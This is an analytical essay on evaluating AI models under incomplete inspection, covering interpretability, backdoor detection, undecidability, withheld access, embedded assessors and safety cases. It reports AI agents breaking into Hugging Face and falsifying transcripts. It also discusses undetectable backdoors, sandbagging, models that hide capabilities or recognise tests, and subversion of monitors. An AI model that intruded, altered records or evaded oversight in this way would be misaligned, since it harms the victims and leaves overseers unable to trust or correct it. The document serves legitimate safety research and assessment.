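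These results don't set the same limit on NLAs, which learn to rebuild the whole activation, not just the part the lens reads. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 is far more than the 10% the word directions account for. But a description can score well without mentioning everything it helps to rebuild. If a passage is in Spanish, the word "Spanish" may be enough for the reconstructor to fill in many details that usually go with it. An unusual detail, such as a hidden rule about when to misbehave, would be harder to fill in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a backdoor may be unable to put its trigger into words, even if other methods can detect it in the model's activations. They are unsure whether an NLA would find the trigger.

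## Whether partial inspection is worth having without complete inspection

Probes, feature dictionaries and natural language autoencoders each leave part of a model unexamined. Some people who work on AI safety conclude that such methods are worth very little until one of them can examine the whole model.

One view is that partial inspection is useful mainly as a step towards a complete method. An assessor inspects a powerful model to be sure it contains nothing dangerous, and a method that covers only part of the model can't guarantee that. Using it may even make matters worse, because developers who keep changing a design until the method finds no faults may end up with a design whose faults lie in the parts it doesn't cover.

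### Whether anything short of a guarantee has value

Partial inspection gives no guarantee about the whole model, but it may still be useful. It may do little against a system that can find and exploit gaps in the inspection, just as locking nine doors out of ten does little against a burglar who tries every door.

Most faults aren't deliberately hidden from inspection. If a model picked up dangerous chemistry from its training data, there is no particular reason for that knowledge to be stored in the parts the scan doesn't cover. In the running example, the scan catches 120 of the 200 models that have the dangerous capability, which is worthwhile even though it misses the other 80.

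An assessor can act on a fault without inspecting the whole model. For example, an assessor who finds a working backdoor can stop the release without knowing what else the model contains.

### Choosing designs until the scan is clean

The objection about selection is harder to dismiss. How much it matters depends on what the developer does after a bad result.

If the developer discards each flagged model and builds an unrelated one until one passes, the model that passes has a 10% probability of having the capability, the same as any other model with one clean result. Discarding flagged models therefore doesn't make a clean result less reliable.

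But a developer's designs are usually related. Suppose two of them share the training data that would produce the capability, so either both have it or neither does. If the scan flags one and passes the other, and its errors on the two are independent, the probability that they have the capability is 40%. An assessor who hears only about the second scan would estimate 10%. Assessors therefore need to know how many versions the developer scanned and the results.

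The developer might instead retrain each flagged model until it passes. Retraining might remove the capability, or it might remove only the sign that the scan detects. Of 1,000 models in the running example, the scan flags 120 that have the capability and 80 that don't. If all 200 eventually pass, the result depends on how often retraining only hides the capability:

| Share of the 120 in which retraining only hides the capability | Models with the capability among the 1,000 that pass | Probability after a clean result |
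|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 8% |
| One in six | 100 | 10% |
| Half | 140 | 14% |
| All | 200 | 20% |

The last row shows the case the completeness argument warns about, where a clean result is worth nothing. In the first row, using the scan to guide retraining makes a clean result slightly *more* reassuring. An assessor can get some idea of which row applies by running a different scan that the developer never used during retraining. This works only until the developer starts retraining against the new scan too.

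The blue team's defeat in the sandbagging game shows how much worse detection can get when someone deliberately works against it. Ordinary retraining might weaken detection less, since nobody is trying to hide anything.

### A signal with different errors

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considers partial methods useful even though they will not provide a guarantee. He argued in 2025 that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing, as currently practised, will reliably reveal deception in systems far more intelligent than people.

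Nanda says that interpretability tools miss things and that nobody has the right answers to check them against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside their tidier structures. Nobody knows whether researchers might need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% of it to show that it has no mechanism for deception. Nanda used to think interpretability was the only reliable approach. He now thinks he was holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either.

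Nanda still wants assessors to use interpretability, because its errors should differ from those of behavioural tests, and a second method with different errors adds information even if it is no more accurate. A probe that uses little compute could monitor all of a model's traffic and trigger a check that uses more when it fires. Researchers could also use internal readings to make a model less likely to recognise a test, or to suggest explanations for strange behaviour that they then test by other means. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than about drawing conclusions from finding nothing.

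His case depends on the errors being different. Even then, a second signal is of little use to an assessor who can't tell how much weight to give it. In the sandbagging game, the errors were different, at least for Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust its probes enough to benefit.

### The hope of a medical scan

Amodei wants a "brain scan" for AI models, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses in a model's safeguards. In his essay he bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. He also set Anthropic the goal of having methods by 2027 that can reliably detect most model problems.

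Even finding most problems would not guarantee that a model is safe, because some would be missed. Amodei says that progress is not all-or-nothing and that each advance makes problems easier to diagnose. He mentions an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it without needing a complete account of the model, some with the help of interpretability tools.

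Amodei compares the process to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again to see whether it worked. The objection about selection applies to the second scan. Doctors can follow patients for years and learn whether a better scan means better health. AI assessors seldom have that kind of follow-up, so they may not know whether the treatment removed the fault or only hid it from the scan.

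In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject the programme that Amodei was promoting, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by working out its internal mechanisms. They argue that years of effort have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave, and blame the field's flawed founding assumption.

### A critic who revised his view

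Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, thought that simpler methods can usually do better whatever useful things interpretability does. He also criticised the plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking for dangerous ones. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, so a feature related to lying doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. If he is right, even a complete list wouldn't give the guarantee that the completeness argument requires.

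There may be no single complete list of an AI's features. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that different teams mapped the features of the same AI and got different results. A feature that researchers labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection at all.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* opens with a note in which Charbel-Raphaël says that he erred towards claims that were too strong, to start a discussion. Richard Ngo replied in a comment that people can rarely foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough, and gave the example of trying to describe the applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was. That is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't help an assessor who has to decide about a model this month.

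About a year and a half later, Charbel-Raphaël rated how well each of his claims had held up. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he thought he might have been wrong about whether researchers could list a model's features. He had called auditing deception with interpretability "out of reach", which he now considered a little too strong. He suggested saying instead that auditing deception *without* interpretability was much simpler at the time. He had mostly stopped worrying that publishing interpretability research would be dangerous.

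He kept the main criticism, with some hesitation. He still couldn't name a technique from mechanistic interpretability that beat older methods on a realistic task, apart from tasks that are themselves about interpretability. He also described how a list of features could mislead. If researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a backdoored model using only text that never triggers the backdoor, he expected them to find no feature for deception. He conceded that this test may be a little unfair to the method.

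### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test whether the part of a model they understand accounts for everything important the model does by deleting the rest and checking whether the model performs as before. A positive result should impress someone who holds the completeness view, but current methods fall well short of it. Charbel-Raphaël points out that a copy rebuilt from features that capture 65% of the variance would be a very poor model.

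Nanda's position needs a more modest result. On models with known faults, adding an internal scan should catch faults that behavioural tests miss, without too many false alarms. To meet Charbel-Raphaël's criticism, the internal method should instead beat the best simple alternative on a realistic task.

The 2026 results mostly support Nanda's position. Natural language autoencoders helped an automated auditor find a hidden objective that its other tools usually missed. This result is weaker evidence against Charbel-Raphaël's position, because researchers had planted the objective, and in a different experiment simply giving the text to a stronger model worked better. The result barely affects the completeness argument, because the auditor still failed in most attempts.

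*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects to judging interpretability research by tasks with known answers. It accepts that tools for reading activations can be useful but argues that usefulness is not the same as understanding. On such tasks, researchers can at least count a tool's wrong reports. The objection is stronger when an assessor applies the same tool to a new model and has no answers to compare with.

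### Whether complete access would settle the matter

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, is sometimes taken to show that an assessor who could read every weight and activation, and run the model as often as they liked, still couldn't fully assess it. The theorem concerns what a program does rather than its code. If some programs have a given behavioral property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has that property.

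Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program will ever print a certain dangerous recipe. For any program $A$, we can write a new program that runs $A$ without printing anything and then prints the recipe. The new program prints the recipe if and only if $A$ stops, so the checker could tell whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so the perfect checker can't exist.

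*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that no procedure can decide whether an AI system is aligned, if the system can carry out any computation and has an unlimited range of inputs. But as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains, the theorem only rules out a procedure that works for every program. It leaves open whether someone can check a particular program, which is usually what an assessor needs to do.

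The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a finite network with bounded inputs. If a language model accepts prompts up to a fixed length and writes at most a fixed number of tokens, it always stops, and there are only finitely many prompts. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the input is $L$ bits long, a checker could try all $2^L$ inputs.

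In practice, nobody could test an AI system on every possible prompt. There are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of twenty tokens, and a billion computers, each testing a billion prompts a second, would need more than $10^{64}$ times the age of the universe to get through them. Many real prompts are far longer.

A cleverer procedure might avoid trying the inputs one by one, but the general problem remains hard. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) examines the problem of deciding whether any input makes a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, give a positive answer. For some classes of transformers, no procedure can always settle the question. Such a procedure exists if the inputs have a maximum length, or if the network calculates with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do, but the computation required may grow exponentially with the size of the problem,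 or faster.

An AI agent can bring back the original difficulty because it runs a model in a loop, which may never stop if nothing limits the number of rounds. Melo and colleagues recommend a fixed limit, which makes checking possible in principle again. They also describe a filter that checks every output and replaces any that fails with a harmless one. This guarantees that every output meets the filter's standard without anyone inspecting the model. But someone still has to write a standard that captures what people mean by harm, which they consider the main practical difficulty.

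Cryptography sets a different limit on inspection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer using particular training methods can plant a backdoor in a simple classifier so that no efficient algorithm can detect it, even with the full network and its training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

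*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* responds to impossibility arguments by saying that what is impossible for programs in general may still be possible for most programs that matter. For example, people formally verify complex software, including parts of operating systems. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the impossibility theorems settle the question. It is less reassuring about language models, because people write such software so that others can reason about it, and training doesn't produce weights that way.

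Even a complete table of a model's answers wouldn't settle every question about its capabilities. If one answer is a laboratory protocol, the assessor still has to find out whether the protocol works, which no inspection of the model's internals can show.

### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers such as the Apple I, as neuroscientists study a brain. They had all the data, because others had already photographed the chip, mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors and built a simulator that could run its games. The simulator recorded the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second.

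Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to that description.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes disabling a chip's transistors one at a time and checking whether the chip could still start three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needed and another didn't, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

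"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports that the activity of some transistors in a simulated chip strongly tracked the brightness of the latest point on the screen, although those transistors weren't directly involved in setting it. An AI assessor using a probe can likewise mistake a property that can be read from a model's activations for one that the model uses.

Other methods found real structure in the chip. One analysis of all the transistors together identified the clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Another method, used to infer which parts influence which, got some of the connections right and others wrong. None of these results came close to explaining how the chip processes information.

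The study doesn't show that the chip was impossible to understand from the data. Jonas and Kording recorded only the start of three games, with no player input. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative with simpler programs that each repeat one operation. They used mostly classic methods, and accept that newer ones might do better. In a response to the study, Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that researchers could work out what each module of the chip does, then use the wiring to assemble a description that would satisfy an engineer. This requires knowing what the modules are, which is much harder for a brain, and probably for a language model too.

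The complete record did let anyone with the simulator see exactly what the chip would do with a given game by running it. An assessor with a model's weights can do the same for a given prompt. But the record doesn't include an explanation that holds beyond the recorded cases, which the assessor needs to say anything about prompts nobody has run.

### A guarantee or a better bet

On the podcast AXRP (2023), the alignment researcher Mark Xu considers an AI system that has killed nobody in any situation in its training set. He says this gives him "some amount of belief", but no guarantee, that it won't kill anyone in new situations.

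Much of the dispute about partial inspection depends on whether the assessor needs a guarantee or only better odds of being right. If a single missed fault would be intolerable, the assessor needs a guarantee that covers every case, and no current method of inspection provides one for a large model, even with complete access. An assessor with one model to judge may need only better odds. In the running example, a clean scan lowers the probability of the dangerous capability from 20% to 10%, which is an improvement even though the model may still have it.

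## What withheld access tells an assessor

If a developer refuses to allow a scan, the assessor has no result, but the refusal might mean that the developer has something to hide. How much suspicion the refusal should raise depends on how often developers with harmless models would also refuse.

### The disclosure argument

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument for treating a seller's silence as bad news when the seller knows a product's quality and can prove it. Suppose five people are selling used cars worth $1,000, $3,000, $5,000, $7,000 and $9,000, and each can show an unforgeable certificate of the car's value. If nobody showed one, buyers would pay the average, $5,000, so the owners of the two best cars show theirs. The remaining cars are worth $3,000 on average, so the owner of the $5,000 car shows a certificate too. The average falls to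 $2,000, and the owner of the $3,000 car does the same. Only the $1,000 car is left, and buyers know its value without seeing a certificate.

By the same reasoning, developers with safe AI models would open them to inspection, and customers should assume the worst about models that stay closed. But the reasoning holds only if sellers know the quality of what they sell and can prove it cheaply, and if buyers believe the proof.

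If each certificate costs $2,500, the owners of the two best cars still buy one and the other three owners stay silent. The owner of the $5,000 car stays silent because he would have only $2,500 left after paying for a certificate, while the three uncertified cars are worth $3,000 on average. If a certificate costs $4,500, nobody buys one, and buyers learn nothing from silence.

An AI developer has to reveal some trade secrets to prove its claims about a model. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic keeps its models' architecture from METR's evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share such details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. It would have this reason to withhold the architecture whether the model was harmless or dangerous.

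Granting access also adds security risk, since every person and machine with access to the weights is another target for thieves. In August 2026 the evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

An AI developer may also not know whether its model has a hidden capability, because nobody can interpret most of the internals. In that case it has no bad news to conceal, but it also can't prove that the model is safe. Even a developer that rightly believes its model is harmless can offer only tests and scans. In the running example, a clean scan would still leave a 10% probability of danger, so this developer gains less from openness than the owner of a good car does.

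The disclosure argument is much stronger when the assessor asks for something small. For example, a developer could say how many versions of a model it scanned before one passed. Answering would take almost no effort and wouldn't help a competitor, so it would be hard to find an innocent explanation for a refusal.

### How much a refusal should raise suspicion

To work out the effect of any kind of resistance, the assessor multiplies the odds that the model has the dangerous capability by this ratio:

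$$\frac{P(\text{resistance} \mid \text{capability})}{P(\text{resistance} \mid \text{no capability})}$$

Suppose developers refuse a request that is easy to grant 60% of the time if the model has the capability and 20% of the time if it doesn't. A refusal is then three times as likely if the model has the capability, so in the running example it changes the odds that the model has it from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, which raises the probability from 20% to 43%. Agreement is half as likely if the model has the capability (40% against 80%), so it lowers the probability from 20% to 11% before the assessor has examined anything.

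The ratio depends on why the system is hard to inspect. The percentages here are invented:

| What limits the assessor | Chance if the model has the capability | Chance if it does not | Probability of the capability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can interpret the internals | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| The developer gives no outsider this kind of access | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| The developer refuses a cheap request that would reveal no secrets | 60% | 20% | 43% |
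| The model behaves differently when it recognises a test | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| The developer retired the model on a fixed schedule | 30% | 30% | 20% |

Uninterpretable internals are not a sign of danger, because current methods leave most of a harmless model unexplained too. It is more suspicious if a model behaves differently when tested, since a model that can recognise a test and adapt to it is probably capable in other ways. But I would put little weight on the exact ratio of 2, because a harmless model may also behave more carefully when it suspects a test.

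The 43% probability that a model is dangerous after a refused request is based on the assumption that the developer knows what its model can do. If developers with dangerous models know about the capability only half the time, and otherwise refuse as often as developers with harmless ones, their chance of refusing falls from 60% to 40%. That is twice the chance for developers with harmless models, so a refusal raises the probability that the model is dangerous only to 33%.

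An innocent reason for resistance doesn't reassure the assessor either. With a likelihood ratio of 1, the probability stays at 20%, whereas a clean scan would have lowered it to 10%.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, could see during six days at the company. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

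The investigators could not run the main model in the attack, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and stated that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The lack of access is weak evidence that the model had other dangerous abilities, because a developer would probably lock away any model known to have taken part in a break-in. But it prevented the investigators from testing what else the model would do in new situations.

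They also had little reason to trust the records completely, because the agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts. All the successful alterations METR found were small and easy to spot, but its automated search missed several known cases, and it expects the true share to be somewhat higher. METR could not rule out that agents had also changed records after the fact.

Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the words "activation" and "interpretability" appear in neither METR's report nor OpenAI's. As far as the two reports show, nobody examined the main model's internals during the incident or afterwards. Activations could have provided evidence that didn't depend on what the agents wrote. They might not have settled much, since, as Henry acknowledges, current tools struggle with long, multi-step tasks.

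OpenAI's response to requests for data is mildly reassuring. The company first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. A developer with something to hide would have had reason to stop at the first set.

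The larger set also let the investigators estimate their coverage. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. This is a good figure for the message board, but it doesn't measure coverage of conduct that left no messages there.

Three people couldn't read all this material, as many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They delegated much of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, including missing a large amount of data. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also instances of Sol, and METR says it couldn't rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis.

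METR therefore called its answers preliminary and confined them to seven questions agreed with OpenAI, such as which models took part and whether they concealed their actions. The investigation did not cover the questions an assessor would most need answered before trusting a similar model: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances.

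According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Hugging Face investigators could do neither for the main model.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies for longer periods. According to Reuters, the six METR employees with staff-level access at Anthropic can report on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers can conduct only a narrow investigation and need approval to publish.

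Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from a separate METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

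Anthropic said these redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible for a study of how much AI accelerates Anthropic's own research, since rivals could use the details whether or not they were alarming. The redactions are therefore only weak evidence of bad news. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check which one fits best.

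OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them some of the resources its researchers use, including saved versions of models, source code and training data, depending on the task.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
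| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain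 how that limits its conclusions. Each report will also list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

These rights matter for the disclosure argument because a buyer can draw a conclusion from a missing certificate only if they know the seller could have shown one. Without a list of unassessed questions, a reader couldn't tell whether OpenAI had closed off a subject or Apollo had never asked about it.

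### Small teams and incomplete access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say these terms fall well short of it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx says employees are valuable because they tell assessors what they are missing.

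Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. These reasons are legitimate, but broad enough that OpenAI could also use them to withhold a document that is merely embarrassing. OpenAI says that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

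thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor could learn a good deal about one training run and still not know whether the company acts on its own warnings. OpenAI's retreat from Altman's promise is a reason to trust its promises less. It is much weaker evidence about any particular model, because the company negotiated terms for a whole programme.

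Team size limits what assessors can achieve, even with generous access. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. His work may give him an interest in larger audits, but the Hugging Face investigators had the same difficulty.

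A small team can still find faults. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities.

Independence is harder to judge than size. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation apart from the free credits, but it disclosed that some of its judgment calls in drafting and redaction were affected by not wanting to discourage developers from inviting outsiders, though it stands by its conclusions.

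GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are well short of continuous assessment, although OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a longer one in early 2027.

### Checking a claim without handing over the model

A developer worried about revealing its secrets could let an assessor run an analysis without seeing the model. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from all its weights. In practice, changing even one weight gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights. The developer and the assessor then agree on a program, such as one that asks the model 1,000 questions and reports only the number of correct answers.

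The evaluation program runs on a processor with a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside it. The program calculates the fingerprint of the weights it receives and includes that fingerprint in its report with the score. The processor signs the report and a fingerprint of the program with a key that its manufacturer built in. The assessor checks the signature and both fingerprints without seeing the weights. The questions can also stay hidden from the developer, so it can't train the model on them.

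If the hardware works as designed, the signed report proves that the agreed program ran on the model with that fingerprint and produced that score. The developer could still have submitted a safer model than the one it sells. Ruling this out would require the machines that serve customers to prove that they run a model with the same fingerprint.

Suppose an assessor without such hardware thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the developer would report a clean result whatever the scan found. In the running example, a clean report would lower the probability of the capability from 20% to 13%. With trustworthy hardware, the same report would lower it to 10%. But the hardware can't make the scan more sensitive, so a clean result from a weak scan would still be little evidence that the capability is absent.

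An assessor limited to a program agreed in advance also can't follow up on unexpected results. The Hugging Face investigators learned much by returning with new questions, and here each new question would need another agreement. Letting the assessor run any program would defeat the purpose, because enough answers could reveal the architecture or even the weights. The hardware isn't perfectly secure either. Researchers with physical access have extracted secret keys from several commercial designs, so a neutral party, rather than the developer, should host the machine.

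If the method became cheap and reliable, trade secrets would be a much weaker reason to refuse an inspection. Suppose developers with harmless models then refused 5% of the time instead of 20%, while those with dangerous models still refused 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 12, and a refusal would raise the probability that the model has the capability from 20% to 75%.

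## From incomplete evidence to a decision

Whatever probability an assessor assigns to a dangerous capability, somebody still has to decide whether to release the model and on what terms. A 10% chance may justify restricting one model but not another, depending on how much harm the restrictions would prevent and what drawbacks they would have.

### When to add safeguards

Suppose a developer can release a model as it is or add safeguards, such as filters on its answers and checks on its customers. The safeguards cost $c$ whether or not the model has the capability, and they prevent a loss $L$ if it does. If the probability of the capability is $p$, going without safeguards means an expected loss of $pL$. The safeguards are worth their cost when $pL > c$, or

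$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

In the running example, suppose the safeguards cause a loss of 4 and prevent a loss of 50, in any unit that lets the developer compare lost sales with damage to other people. The threshold is then 4/50, or 8%. One clean scan leaves a probability of 10%, so the expected loss without the safeguards is 5. Since this is more than 4, the developer should add them, even though there is a 90% chance that the model lacks the capability.

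The formula should include only the loss that the safeguards would prevent. Withholding the model has a separate threshold. Suppose the safeguards leave a loss of 10 that only withholding would prevent, and withholding costs 5 more than the safeguards. The developer should then withhold the model when the probability exceeds 50%, so it would withhold a model flagged by the first scan, at 60%.

### What a further scan is worth

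A second scan helps the developer only if its result could change the decision. Suppose it is independent of the first and has the same 60% sensitivity and 10% false-positive rate. Of 1,000 models that have passed one scan, 100 have the capability. The second scan correctly flags 60 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900.

The remaining 850 pass, and 40 of these have the capability. That 4.7% is below the threshold, so the developer releases all 850 without safeguards and expects to lose $40 \times 50 = 2{,}000$. Safeguards for the 150 flagged models cost $150 \times 4 = 600$. The total is 2,600, or 2.6 per model, compared with 4 if every model gets safeguards. The scan is therefore worth up to 1.4 per model, and the developer should run it if it costs less than that, including the cost of any delay.

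If the second scan's sensitivity is only 20%, a clean result leaves a probability of 9%. The developer would add safeguards after either result, so the scan has no value for this decision, even though it provides some evidence.

| Sensitivity of the second scan | After a clean result | Safeguards after a clean result? | Value of the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0% | Yes | 0 |
| 40% | 6.9% | No | 0.5 |
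| 60% | 4.7% | No | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1.2% | No | 2.8 |

The scan has value only if its sensitivity is above about 30%. Concealment can push it below that threshold, since a model that hid its ability two times in three would cut the scan's sensitivity from 60% to 20%. A second scan is worth less if it shares the first one's blind spots. In the earlier case where the same capabilities were hard for both scans to detect, two clean results left a 7.2% probability that the model had the capability, and the second scan would be worth only about 0.4.

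Inspection is worth most when the probability is already near the threshold. At 30%, a clean result from the 60% scan would leave 16%, so the developer would add safeguards anyway. A positive result at 1% would raise the probability only to 5.7%, which is still too low to justify them. At 10%, a perfect scan would let the developer add safeguards only when needed, cutting the average cost from 4 to 0.4, so no inspection is worth more than 3.6 for this decision.

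### How a safety case organises the evidence

Unlike a single probability, a *safety case* shows which pieces of evidence it depends on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it.

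A safety case has a main claim at the top, for example that a developer can release a model without safeguards. Sub-claims, each with its own evidence, together support it. A careful author also lists the doubts that would defeat each sub-claim if justified. In the running example, one sub-claim would be that the scan catches the capability 60% of the time, and one doubt would be that the researchers measured this on test models unlike the real one.

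Researchers from Apollo Research and other organisations sketched such a case in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, published on 1 October 2026, reduces the argument to four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. The claims concern *subversion*, which is a model's attempts to get around the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. The doubts in the table are examples.

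| Claim | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion | A training task that rewarded getting around a monitor |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion | Signs that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests |
| The model never attempted subversion while in use inside the company | A recorded attempt that nobody had noticed |
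| The developer would detect subversive reasoning | A demonstration that the model can plan subversion without writing the plan down |

These claims are about propensity, so a case that a model can't do something would need other claims. They also depend on one another. If the developer would have missed subversive reasoning, a record with no attempts is much weaker evidence that there were none. A developer who is 95% sure of each claim can't be 95% sure of all four unless they are all true or all false together. If the claims were independent, the developer could be only about 81% sure of all four.

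Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators organise their work around verifying or falsifying such claims. This suits a small team, which can concentrate on the claim the rest of the case relies on most.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

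*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, reports that the guidelines require a second person to look for weaknesses in the case, estimate the risk separately, and write a dissent report. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a later discovery, such as a new security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

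The plan for pausing is arguably the most useful part, because it lets new evidence change the case after the review. But The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't govern internal use or public release.

### A safety case under outside review

Anthropic's February 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 works much like a safety case. Its main claim is that the risk of the model's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe is very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates the four general claims that support it:

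| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| A model trained with current practices is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree |
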